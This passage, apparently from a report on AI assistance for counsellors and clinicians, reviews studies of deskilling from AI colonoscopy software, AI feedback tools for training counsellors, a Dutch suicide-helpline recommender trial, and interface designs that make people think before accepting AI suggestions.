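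Budzyń and colleagues accept that workload could have affected the result. They explain that Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. This may also have changed the mix of patients, not just the workload. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remained. She also notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

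Results from the days when the software was on add to the doubt. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of procedures on those days, below the 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. They may have lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it. But busier doctors, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also lower detection whether the software was on or off, and the gap between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent could be chance.

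Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period to limit the effect of trends over time, and argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in three months for reasons other than AI use. Osmani asks whether the doctors could lose a skill that quickly or had only changed their habits. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a doctor might correct a habit within days, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

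In a December 2025 reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described it as a way of generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials, but did not discuss workload again.

### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

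| Doctors | What counted | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | Any adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' performance hardly changed. The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did no better after the AI was removed than before they had it.

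Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the contrast with Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may have worn off. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied much on the software, since their detection didn't rise while they had it.

The Norwegian study could also have missed a real decline. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Norwegian study also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so it couldn't have detected a decline limited to polyps that small.

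In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues report on a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. From 2021 to 2023, detection rates in procedures without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had started with higher rates improved. Pedersen and colleagues point out, however, that gains from three years of ordinary practice could have hidden some harm from the AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the findings but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

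Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the Japanese data doctors found more invasive cancers without AI (31) than with it (16). They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answers that the numbers are small and that the gap probably reflects unmeasured differences between patients. If patients differed that much between rooms, they may also have differed from one year to the next, which would make the reassuring result on skill less certain too.

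### What clinicians fear

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77 per cent of American doctors and 70 per cent of nurses were concerned about deskilling. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 203 doctors and 152 nurses online in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer, which sells software and information services to hospitals. With samples this small, the gap between doctors and nurses could be due to chance.

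Other surveys give very different figures. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88 per cent of doctors were at least mildly concerned about losing skills, and those early in their careers were more concerned. Diagnostic Imaging reports a survey in which only 39 per cent of clinicians expressed concern about over-reliance and skill loss. None of these surveys tested anyone's skill, so they are evidence only of worry.

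### Pilots, accountants and counsellors

People who worry about deskilling often mention pilots. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite *Flying the needles*, a 2016 paper by Haslbeck and Hoermann, for the claim that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. Manual flying is partly a physical skill, so its decline wouldn't show that pilots had also become worse at judging, for example, when to abandon a landing. That kind of judgement is closer to what a counsellor needs.

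Office work may be a better comparison. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A counsellor might similarly forget the steps for referring a child at risk if software had always supplied them.

Colonoscopy mainly tests whether a doctor notices something. The nearest equivalent for a counsellor is judging risk, such as recognising a possible warning sign when a client mentions giving away a pet. If the Polish result is right, it gives more reason to worry about counsellors' vigilance than about their writing.

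*Augmentation or erosion?* searched the medical literature and found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. None of the research on the Indian crisis line, HAILEY or Tutor CoPilot tested experienced helpers without the tool after long use. The software company's outages were the closest to such a test, but they showed only that agents were no slower, which is little evidence of the quality of their replies. In the patent-law trial, using AI made senior lawyers better at unaided work, which is some evidence against deskilling in professional writing, at least over a few months.

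### Which skills are worth keeping

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that skill reallocation isn't harmful in itself. A doctor who spends less effort scanning every frame might take more care to expose hidden parts of the bowel or to decide which growths matter. They think it becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the software is missing, faulty or misleading. They also say the Polish study shows that reallocation is already happening, but the study didn't measure where the doctors' attention went, and no measure of their unaided work clearly improved.

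Doctors who always have a good tool may still serve patients better than doctors who never had one. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at hospitals with the AI software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at hospitals without it. In customer support, an agent who can no longer recite the returns policy has lost little if the software always gets it right, and can use the time saved to help a customer with a harder problem.

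The invented counsellor from the start of this subject, whose unaided replies slipped from 70 to 64 while assisted ones reached 84, shows how strong this case can be. If a share p of the replies has to be unaided, the average quality is

84(1 − p) + 64p = 84 − 20p

which stays above the original 70 as long as p is below 0.7. With one unaided reply in ten, the counsellor gains 14 points on nine replies and loses 6 on the other, so the total gain is 21 times the loss.

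That calculation weights every reply equally, which is hard to defend if the unaided reply goes to a suicidal client. It also assumes that the tool improves an expert's replies, but the best customer-support agents did slightly worse work with their tool.

Outages are the most obvious case where helpers still need their own skill. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warns that a cyber-attack could suddenly leave health professionals without AI they have come to depend on. A clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the system is back, but a crisis line can't ask a client to wait. Everyone knows when the software is down, though, so a supervisor can bring in more staff or give each counsellor fewer chats.

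Wrong suggestions come without that warning. If a draft recommends breathing exercises to a client who has said they trigger panic, the counsellor has to remember this to reject the draft. A helpline could therefore let its counsellors get slower at writing replies and still catch bad drafts, but not if they stop listening or judging risk. If the whole team has lost the same skill, one software fault could affect many clients before anyone notices.

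On the telephone, counsellors also have to compose their replies, and they have only seconds to do it. Full AI drafts take over this skill most completely, so the crisis-line counsellors who feared being unprepared for calls had good reason to worry. Writing some chats unaided would give them practice at finding their own words, but not at hearing a change in someone's voice or deciding how long to let a silence last.

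## Feedback after the helper has written a reply

Helpers who write every reply themselves and see the AI's comments only afterwards still practise composing, which the AI does for them when it writes full drafts. Most of these tools are for trainees, who practise on simulated clients. In two randomised trials, people who received comments then wrote more empathic replies without help than people who had only practised. However, both trials tested participants in the same session and used mainly software to score the replies.

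### The training loop

One simulated client in Louie and colleagues' trial of CARE is a 35-year-old veteran who wants to reconnect with his children but faces legal barriers and disapproving parents. He describes his frustration, and the trainee has to reply without on-screen suggestions.

After a trainee sends a reply, the software identifies a strength or a weakness, and for each weakness it gives a reason and an alternative. One trainee asked the veteran whether his parents had seen his efforts. The software suggested asking him to say more about how he had been trying to show them. The veteran could answer the trainee's question with a yes or no, but the alternative called for a description. The trainee liked the alternative because it seemed likely to make the veteran think more.

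The last step is to revise the reply. In this trial the chat carried on, so trainees could use the advice only in their next message. In a later classroom version, students compare the two wordings, consider how the client would have reacted to each, and write what they would say now.

The reason is probably the part of a comment that helps a novice most with a different client. *First, Do No Harm* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a client who wonders if people would be better off without them. A novice answers that the client's family surely loves them. This sounds kind, but it may stop the client from saying more, and the novice hasn't asked about suicide. If the comment offered only a better sentence, the novice would have to work out why it was better.

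Xu and colleagues built an AI supervisor to find such mistakes and explain them. They trained it by rewarding explanations that helped a weaker language model spot the mistake without giving away the answer. Counselling students felt more confident after using the supervisor, but the researchers didn't test whether they made fewer mistakes.

The loop also needs a believable client. Language models given only simple instructions tend to play patients badly. In one experiment that Louie and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 described its depression in formal, diagnostic language. For CARE, experienced counsellors supplied cases and rules of behaviour, such as telling the model to doubt suggestions and not to be too good at recognising its own problems. At least 88 of the 94 trainees rated each client as authentic, though trainees with so little experience may not be the best judges. Some trainees felt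 rushed because the client replied almost instantly.

### The two versions of CARE

The first version of CARE suggested techniques and example replies during the practice chat itself. Hsu and colleagues built it for 7 Cups, a peer-support platform with hundreds of thousands of trained volunteers, and trained it on the platform's chats. They hoped that volunteers would learn from the example replies. They evaluated the tool with usage logs, questionnaires and interviews, and concluded that it particularly helped novices in difficult situations.

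A trainee using that version could get through a difficult moment by sending a suggested reply. In the later version, the trainee has to write a reply first, even a bad one. Louie and colleagues made this change because they wanted trainees to struggle productively, and they cited evidence that live suggestions can distract learners and make them over-reliant. HAILEY falls between the two because it comments on a draft the helper has written but not yet sent.

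The alternatives in the later version are also suggested replies, though they arrive too late to use in the message they were written for. Several trainees read them mid-chat and borrowed their wording for the next message, and one said that an alternative had rescued a conversation that was going in circles. Trainees therefore had some help during the practice chat, so any test of learning had to take place without the comments.

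### The trial with 94 novices

Most of the trainees had studied psychology, social work or a related subject, and all had less than a year of counselling experience. Each chatted with three simulated clients over 75 minutes. The first and last chats were ten-minute tests without feedback. In between, everyone practised for 20 minutes, and a randomly chosen group could open comments on their replies.

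Software then assessed every reply in the two tests. The table shows the change from the first test to the second, in percentage points of a trainee's replies, with effect sizes in brackets.

| Replies with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (d = −0.52) | +5.4 (d = 0.23) | 15.0 (d = 0.72) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 (d = 0.18) | +3.7 (d = 0.32) | 2.3 (d = 0.20) |
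| Strong questions | +2.4 (d = 0.12) | +6.6 (d = 0.36) | 4.1 (d = 0.22) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 (d = −0.39) | −5.5 (d = −0.28) | 0.4 (d = 0.02) |

A reflection here means restating in different words what a client has just said or implied. Trainees who received feedback improved at reflections and questions, while those who only practised showed no clear improvement in either. But the differences between the groups on these two skills were small enough to be due to chance. Empathy is the only skill for which there is good evidence that the feedback itself made a difference.

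That difference was between medium and large by the usual convention. In a sample that experts annotated, trainees wrote roughly nine replies in ten minutes, so 15 percentage points is between one and two replies per chat. A client might well notice if one more reply in nine showed some understanding, but no real client took part.

Louie and colleagues compare the feedback group's gains in reflections and questions with the gains of d = 0.29 to 0.49 that another study found from human supervision of role-plays. The comparison is encouraging because software can give feedback to any number of trainees at once, but it is inexact because human observers rated the skills in the other study.

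The scoring software was only moderately accurate, with F1 scores (a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1) between 0.56 and 0.77, depending on the skill. Random scoring errors would usually make a real difference harder to detect. More seriously, the researchers trained the scorer largely on the same expert comments they had used to train the feedback tool. Trainees who learned to write what the tool praised would therefore tend to score well, whether or not a client would have felt better understood.

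### Why practice alone could teach the wrong lesson

People who practise without a teacher have to learn from how the client reacts. CARE's simulated clients doubted almost any advice, and both groups gave less bad advice by the end. But the clients responded no differently to a sympathetic message than to a cold one. Trainees who left out sympathy saw no harm from it and could spend the time on another question. Louie and colleagues think this is one reason empathy fell.

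Their other explanation is that the last client, a young adult with family problems and low self-esteem, revealed less about her feelings than the first, so trainees had to ask for basic information and had less emotion to respond to. Everyone met the three clients in the same order, so some of the fall may reflect the change of client rather than anything the trainees learned. This doesn't undermine the comparison between groups, because both met the same clients. The feedback group may even have improved by more than 5.4 points, since they faced the less forthcoming client too.

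The trainees' own accounts also differed. After the last chat, 48 per cent of those who had only practised said they had made good use of suggestions, compared with 14 per cent of those who had received feedback. One trainee in the practice-only group worried about leaving the client "with nothing, and nowhere to go". Some had tried rephrasing the same advice until the client accepted it.

Practice alone also made trainees more confident in their listening skills (d = 0.44), even though their empathy had declined, while the feedback group's confidence barely changed. This difference could be due to chance, but a training programme that asked trainees how much they had improved might have concluded that practice alone was enough.

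Simulated clients would presumably teach more if they responded to warmth. Real clients do, but they can mislead a novice in other ways. One trainee complained that CARE's simulated clients refused every suggestion, whereas most real people would call a suggestion a good idea just to make the counsellor stop. A volunteer who mistakes that politeness for success could learn to give more advice.

### Lend an Ear

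A larger experiment, reported in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), tested whether brief feedback could help people with no interest in becoming counsellors. The researchers recruited 968 Americans who roughly matched the country's population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant had three text conversations of about four minutes on a website called Lend an Ear, where a language model played someone with a problem such as a job loss or a parent's cancer.

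Between conversations, one group received no training and another watched two videos of a communication expert, about a minute and a half in total. A third group received written feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions. A fourth had both the videos and the coach. Unlike CARE, the coach commented on a whole conversation at once, in about 120 words.

A language model scored each conversation on six behaviours. Participants gained points for encouraging the other person to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing that they had understood. They lost points for giving unrequested advice, talking about themselves and brushing feelings aside. The researchers compared each person's first conversation with the average of the other two.

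| Training | Reliably improved | Reliably declined | Average gain over no training, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 1.6% | – |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0.55 |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% | 0.98 |
| Videos and AI coach | 26.3% | 0.4% | 1.26 |

"Reliably" means that the change was too big to attribute to the normal variation between one person's conversations, which Kumar and colleagues estimated from the untrained group. About 5 per cent of people would cross the threshold in one direction or the other by chance, and 4.5 per cent of the untrained group did. A single four-minute chat is a noisy measure of ability, so some of the other 78 per cent may have improved by a useful amount without crossing the threshold.

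In Kumar and colleagues' study, people who only practised hardly changed, whereas in the CARE trial, empathy declined among those who only practised. Kumar and colleagues randomised the order of the scenarios, so no single difficult conversation always came last. This makes it more likely that the last client caused part of the decline in the CARE trial. The two studies also differed in their participants and scoring, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

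The videos reduced unrequested advice about as much as the coach did (by 0.56 and 0.57 standard deviations). It seems that a short general instruction can teach people to stop giving unrequested advice. Personal feedback worked about twice as well as the videos for encouraging the other person to talk, acknowledging feelings and showing understanding. Someone may agree that they should acknowledge feelings and still need to see where they failed to do it.

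Participants were poor judges of how well they had shown understanding. After their conversations, 87 per cent said they had shown quite a bit of understanding or more, but the scoring model rated only 9 per cent as having done so effectively. The model may have been too strict, but participants' ratings of themselves were also almost unrelated to its scores, so those who rated themselves highest scored little better than the rest.

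### Who judges the empathy?

The coach and the scorer in Lend an Ear were both GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and used the same list of good and bad behaviours. As in the CARE trial, participants might have learned to write what the scorer rated highly. Kumar and colleagues therefore asked 150 other people to compare pairs of conversations and choose the one that would make someone feel more heard.

These raters chose the conversation that the model scored higher 93 per cent of the time when the scores were 10 points apart, 73 per cent of the time when they were 5 apart, and about half the time when they were 1 apart. Since the raters received no training and no list of behaviours, the model's scores must reflect something that ordinary readers value.

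The coach raised scores by an average of 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the improved conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the raters' choices suggests about 58 per cent for a gap of that size. By either estimate the benefit is real but modest, and less impressive than "0.98 standard deviations" might suggest. The raters were also reading about someone else's troubles rather than seeking support themselves.

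### Did coached people start to sound alike?

If thousands of volunteers learned from the same software, they might all send clients the same few sentences. One CARE trainee feared becoming "a generic text counselor".

Participants in Lend an Ear rarely copied the coach's sentences. Full recommended phrases appeared in 1.3 per cent of later conversations in the coach group and in one conversation in the group that also had the videos. In about a quarter of conversations, people reused at least three consecutive words of an example, but these were often ordinary phrases such as "tell me more".

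Kumar and colleagues also measured how much each message differed in meaning from the most similar message another participant wrote in the same situation. By the third conversation, people who had watched the videos, with or without the coach, wrote slightly more alike than the untrained group. Those who had only the coach did not differ significantly from the untrained group. The largest shift was 0.024, and typical conversations scored between 0.40 and 0.44. AI models playing the supporter scored about 0.2, so people's messages were still far more varied than the models'.

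Teaching naturally makes helpers' messages somewhat more alike, for example when everyone learns to ask an open question before giving advice. However, these participants received the coach's feedback only twice, and a volunteer who read such comments every week for a year might pick up much more of the wording.

### Feedback in a psychotherapy course

In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) tested a spoken version of CARE for five weeks with 25 doctoral students on a real course, who could ignore the tool. The simulated clients were harder than those in the earlier trial. One played down her suicidal thoughts, and another declared romantic feelings for the therapist.

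After each practice session, the software chose one of four follow-up activities at random. The activities differed in whether the student received AI feedback and whether the questions they answered were about the whole session or particular replies. Because the software chose again after every session, each student could try several. This design, called a micro-randomised trial, gets more information from a small class than assigning each student to one activity for the whole course.

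Students found AI feedback most useful when it came with questions about particular replies. They rated this combination 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for whole-session questions without feedback. Feedback with whole-session questions scored about the same as no feedback. Questions about particular replies may even have been less useful without feedback. Ten of the 15 students who answered a survey about that version wished they knew why the software had picked those replies.

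When students saw the AI's alternative, they kept their original wording in two of 17 responses, copied the alternative in five, and blended the two in ten. Students who reconsidered a reply without seeing an alternative kept it half the time. Seeing the alternative therefore seems to have made them more willing to revise without simply replacing their own words.

Those 17 responses came from the minority who chose to answer. Students answered the questions about particular replies after only 16 of 88 sessions, with or without feedback. They answered the whole-session questions after one of 48 sessions, but a software fault hid those questions in about half of the sessions that should have included them. The fault also weakens the comparison of ratings, although the preferred combination still scored a full point higher when the researchers included the affected sessions.

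In the next practice session, the share of students' replies containing a strong question was 13 percentage points lower after the activity they rated highest than after whole-session questions without feedback. The researchers suggest that students were trying other techniques. That is possible, and a student who replaces a question with a good reflection hasn't necessarily got worse. The difference could also be due to chance. The researchers compared four skills across three activities, and with 12 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one such result almost half the time. Even so, the trial provides no evidence that the feedback students liked best improved their next session.

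The feedback also covered too little for students at this level. It dealt mainly with basic listening, while the course had moved on to therapist-client conflicts and how to end therapy well. Fifteen of the 25 students wanted the criteria to vary more from week to week, and 17 wanted the simulated client to tell them how they had made it feel.

### Too much criticism, too little help

Even accurate feedback can discourage people. In the trial with 94 novices, one trainee received corrections on six of seven replies and began to feel that nothing would satisfy the AI. Louie and colleagues suggest grouping similar faults and showing one example of each. Other trainees noticed comments that contradicted earlier ones or did not account for what the client had already said. An experienced participant found the constant emphasis on empathy "a little scary" in a case involving addiction, where the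 family's safety should have come first.

Tools that only ask questions avoid overwhelming people with corrections, but may leave them unsure what to do. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 329 students in a university design and programming course. The students wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, and received AI comments on their drafts. One group got direct instructions, for example to make a wrong answer more plausible. Another got only questions to reflect on, such as whether one answer stood out. A third got both.

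Students revised 21.1 per cent of drafts after direct instructions, 12.1 per cent after reflective questions and 27.5 per cent after a mixture of the two. The difference between the mixture and direct instructions could be due to chance, but students who received only questions clearly revised less often. Fan takes this as a sign that novices can be overloaded when they have to work everything out themselves. A new volunteer who reads "How might the client have felt?" may not know what was wrong with the reply.

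However, more revision didn't lead to better finished materials, which scored about the same in all three groups, perhaps because most drafts were already good. The students also never had to work without the feedback afterwards. The trial is therefore evidence that purely reflective comments prompt less action, but not much evidence of which kind of comment teaches more.

Another experiment did include a later test without AI. *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026) studied 1,176 first-year science students who wrote arguments from evidence. One group received AI criticism as soon as they finished a draft. A second group had to assess the draft themselves first, and a third also received classmates' comments before seeing the AI's. A comparison group received only classmates' comments. The AI criticised the drafts but didn't rewrite them.

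| Feedback on drafts | Improvement from draft to revision | Later score without AI (4 to 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Classmates only | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| AI straight away | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Self-assessment, then AI | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-assessment, classmates, then AI | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Immediate AI feedback helped students improve their current draft more than classmates' comments did, but it had no detectable benefit when they later wrote alone about a new topic. Students who had assessed their own work first did better on that later task than those who saw the AI's comments immediately (d = 0.39, or 0.48 with classmates' comments as well). They also did more work, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

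Ates's result is compatible with the trial of reflective questions. In both groups that assessed themselves first, students still received specific criticism afterwards. A helpline could do the same by asking trainees what they would change about a reply before showing them the AI's comment. But judging a scientific argument is quite different from judging whether a client feels heard. Trainees may also need to see some good replies before they can assess their own.

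Organisations can't count on trainees to seek out feedback, either. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the student platform, found that when AI help was optional, students went without it for 99 per cent of drafts. They made the most revisions when the software led them from the comments to choosing which suggestions to act on. Some CARE trainees likewise forgot to open their feedback until the chat was over, and wished they had read it sooner.

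### The comparison with live suggestions

None of these trials included a group with live suggestions, so a helpline can't use them to judge whether comments after each reply teach more than suggested replies do. Comparing the two versions of CARE wouldn't answer this question either, because the later version uses a more capable language model and Hsu and colleagues evaluated the first one differently.

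The generation effect suggests that trainees will learn more from comments on a reply they have already tried to write than from live suggestions. But live suggestions let a trainee send a good reply and see the client's response instead of having to imagine it.

A fair test of timing would show two groups of helpers the same suggested replies and vary only when they appeared. If a simulated client said that nobody at work would notice if she left, one group would see a suggested reply before writing, and the other would see it after sending their own. A third group would practise without suggestions. All three would then talk to unfamiliar clients without help, immediately after practice and again some weeks later. Louie and colleagues call for experiments that vary the timing of feedback in this way.

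Such a trial should also check whether people come to depend on the comments. Some CARE trainees wrote every word of their replies themselves, but began to rely on the feedback during practice for reassurance that they still sounded empathetic, and felt less secure without it.

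## Full drafts, partial suggestions and hints during live work

AI help during a real conversation has to reach the helper before they send a reply, unlike feedback given afterwards. A service can choose how much help to show, whether it appears automatically, whether the helper has to write first, and how often the helper can ask for it. Few researchers have tested these choices on helpers, and much of the evidence comes from studies of office writing, programming and a quiz about food.

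### One message, three interfaces

Suppose a client writes to a crisis line: "They let me go on Friday after eleven years. I haven't told my wife. I get dressed and drive around all day. I don't really see the point any more." (This message and the suggestions for it are invented.)

One tool returns a full draft: "I'm so sorry. Losing a job after eleven years must be a shock, and it sounds lonely to keep it to yourself. What makes it hard to tell your wife?" A second offers one sentence, "It sounds lonely to keep this to yourself", which the helper can build into their own message. A third shows only the name of a strategy, "Reflect a feeling".

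| Decision | Full draft | Single sentence | Named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the client at risk? | Notice that the draft leaves out his last sentence | Decide alone | Decide alone |
| Which feeling to respond to | Accept or replace "lonely" | Accept or replace "lonely" | Choose one |
| What to ask, if anything | Accept, change or cut the question | Decide alone | Decide alone |
| How to word it | Approve or edit | Write all but one sentence | Write everything |

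The draft is kind and sensible, but the client's last sentence could mean either that he sees no point in pretending or that he sees no point in living. A helper given the full draft has to look for something missing from a message that seems finished. A helper given a partial suggestion or a hint has to go back to the client's words to finish the message. They might still overlook the last sentence, and it is unclear whether helpers miss fewer risks this way.

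### How much to suggest

*Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu et al., 2023) tested full drafts against single-sentence suggestions for people answering emails. People who received full drafts mostly edited them and skipped outlining and drafting. Those who received sentences still seemed to outline, draft and edit. They took longer but felt more in control of the writing. The sentences came five at a time, and some people complained that they were repetitive or out of context, so short suggestions can also take effort to sort through.

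These results describe how people wrote but don't show what they learned. In the Turkish mathematics trial, hints protected unaided exam scores better than full solutions did, but a hint towards a correct answer is easier to design than a hint towards a good reply.

A service could also combine sentence suggestions with help on the whole message. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) describes an email design for phones that offers sentence suggestions first and then an optional AI pass to improve the full text. A helper using a similar tool would decide what to say before the AI polished it, but would have to reread the result in case the polishing had changed the advice.

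Some tools don't offer any wording for the reply. In *CAIA in Practice*, Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) tested CAIA, a tool for email counselling, with 34 professional counsellors in Germany over four weeks. Trained students played the clients. Five of CAIA's seven functions extract or summarise information, such as what the client wants or a map of their relationships. The other two interpret the case. One generates hypotheses about what is happening between the people involved, and the other suggests what the counsellor might do next, such as ask a particular kind of question. For the man who lost his job, a hypothesis might be that he hides it because he sees himself as the family's provider. The counsellor would have to judge whether that was plausible and whether to raise it.

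Out of 1,128 recorded openings, counsellors opened the two interpretive panels, suggested next steps and hypotheses, 190 and 178 times. They opened the four information panels that the researchers could track about 148 times each on average, a modest difference. The difference was larger while counsellors were writing. They had one of the interpretive panels open in 26 per cent of typing sessions and one of the four information panels open in 18 per cent, which is about three times as often per panel.

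Counsellors may have left the panel open without reading it. The hypotheses drew seven negative comments and three positive ones, and some counsellors called them superficial. Steigerwald and colleagues argue that a hypothesis can prompt useful reflection even when the counsellor disagrees with it. That seems reasonable, but counsellors may also have opened the panel often because the researchers had asked them to explore the tools and leave feedback.

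Counsellors found invented and missing information even in the factual functions. The relationship map drew one positive comment and 14 negative ones, because it gave people the wrong roles and showed some institutions twice. The tool ran on a fairly small language model, so a stronger one might make fewer of these mistakes. The study measured use of the tool but not the quality of the counselling. Email also gives a counsellor time to consider a hypothesis, which live chat often doesn't.

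Safety flags are another kind of partial suggestion. A flag might highlight "I don't really see the point any more" and remind the helper to ask about suicide, leaving them to work out how. Steigerwald and colleagues cite an existing system that flags crisis messages and significantly shortens the time staff take to triage them. However, a helper who gets used to reliable flags may stop looking for risk in unflagged messages. A service could hide the flag until the helper has had a chance to spot the risk, but that would delay the warning.

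### The Dutch helpline trial

Counsellors can get writer's block when a chat becomes difficult, as Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2021) explain in *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline*. To help, they showed counsellors how colleagues had handled similar moments. They later tested an improved version in a randomised trial with real clients, reported in *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2025).

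When a counsellor asked for help, the software searched 3,816 past chats that clients had rated positively and showed the five most similar situations. Each included three earlier messages and the reply that came next. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that counsellors would put ideas in their own words. For the man who lost his job, the counsellor might see replies to five other people who were hiding bad news from their families, and would have to decide whether any of the replies suited him. People had written all the replies, so the software couldn't invent advice, but it could show advice that was wrong for the client.

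Counsellors with and without the tool rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with the statement "I was able to handle difficult situations during this shift". Those with the tool averaged 7.54 and those without it 7.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

The trial was too small to show that the tool made no difference. The researchers wanted 74 counsellors to rate up to ten shifts each, but 48 took part and completed 167 questionnaires, less than a quarter of the possible 740. The counsellors also rated themselves, and the researchers did not measure how clients fared or how well counsellors later worked without the tool.

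The tool didn't seem to slow counsellors down. Replies took 43.8 seconds on average in chats with the tool and 47.3 seconds in ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Chats in which counsellors used the tool were longer (66 minutes against 52). Salmi and colleagues think counsellors turned to it in harder conversations, but counsellors also have more chances to use it in a longer chat.

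Counsellors often asked for suggestions at the wrong time. Of the 180 requests that the researchers could analyse, 28 came during greetings or goodbyes, when counsellors were probably trying the tool out. Another 88 came at other unsuitable moments, such as while the client was still typing or after the counsellor had replied. Two researchers judged that the tool had shown something useful in 53 of the remaining 64 cases. Counsellors adopted a suggestion in 15 of those 53, used parts of one in 21, and wrote something different in 17.

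Salmi and colleagues say that consulting the tool after replying defeats its purpose, and suggest that counsellors didn't yet trust it. But some may have wanted to compare their reply with what a colleague had written, which might be a good way to learn.

### Who starts it, when it appears and how often

When a tool waits for a request, helpers have to recognise that they need help. In the Dutch trial, the software recorded only 188 requests from the 27 counsellors with access, about seven each. Salmi and colleagues suggest that the tool could instead appear after the counsellor has been inactive for a while. This might help a counsellor who is stuck, but it would interrupt one who is thinking, and could anchor them to its suggestion when they were about to find a better reply.

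CAIA avoids some of this by preparing new material after each client message but keeping it in closed panels, so the counsellor doesn't have to wait for it or look at it. A crisis chat service might do the same with strategy names and let only safety flags appear automatically.

A service can also make the helper type something before any suggestion appears, as HAILEY does. A counsellor who has already written "What do you mean when you say you don't see the point?" can more easily notice that the AI's draft asks only about the man's wife. But writing first takes time, and the counsellor may discard the wording. A helper who is stuck may have nothing to type, so the tool could accept a short note such as "find out if he's safe". Busy helpers could bypass the rule by typing "ok".

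Pham and colleagues doubt that asking counsellors to approve full drafts keeps them engaged. They propose limiting the number of drafts in each conversation or allowing them only in certain phases, but they didn't test either idea. With a limit of three drafts in a chat of 20 replies, a counsellor would write at least 17 replies and have to decide when to use a draft. The nearest evidence is from Wu and colleagues' puzzle study, which didn't establish that increasing the penalty for using help improves learning.

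A counsellor might also use all three drafts in the first ten minutes and have none left when the client mentions suicide, so the limit shouldn't apply to safety flags. Allowing drafts only in later phases of a chat would address the complaint that they suggested coping techniques too soon, but a new volunteer may most need an example at the start.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic pauses for this purpose before AI suggestions were common. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether the idea works for AI advice, using 199 Americans recruited online.

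Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others were given one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people identified the ingredient to replace.

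| | Correct, all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

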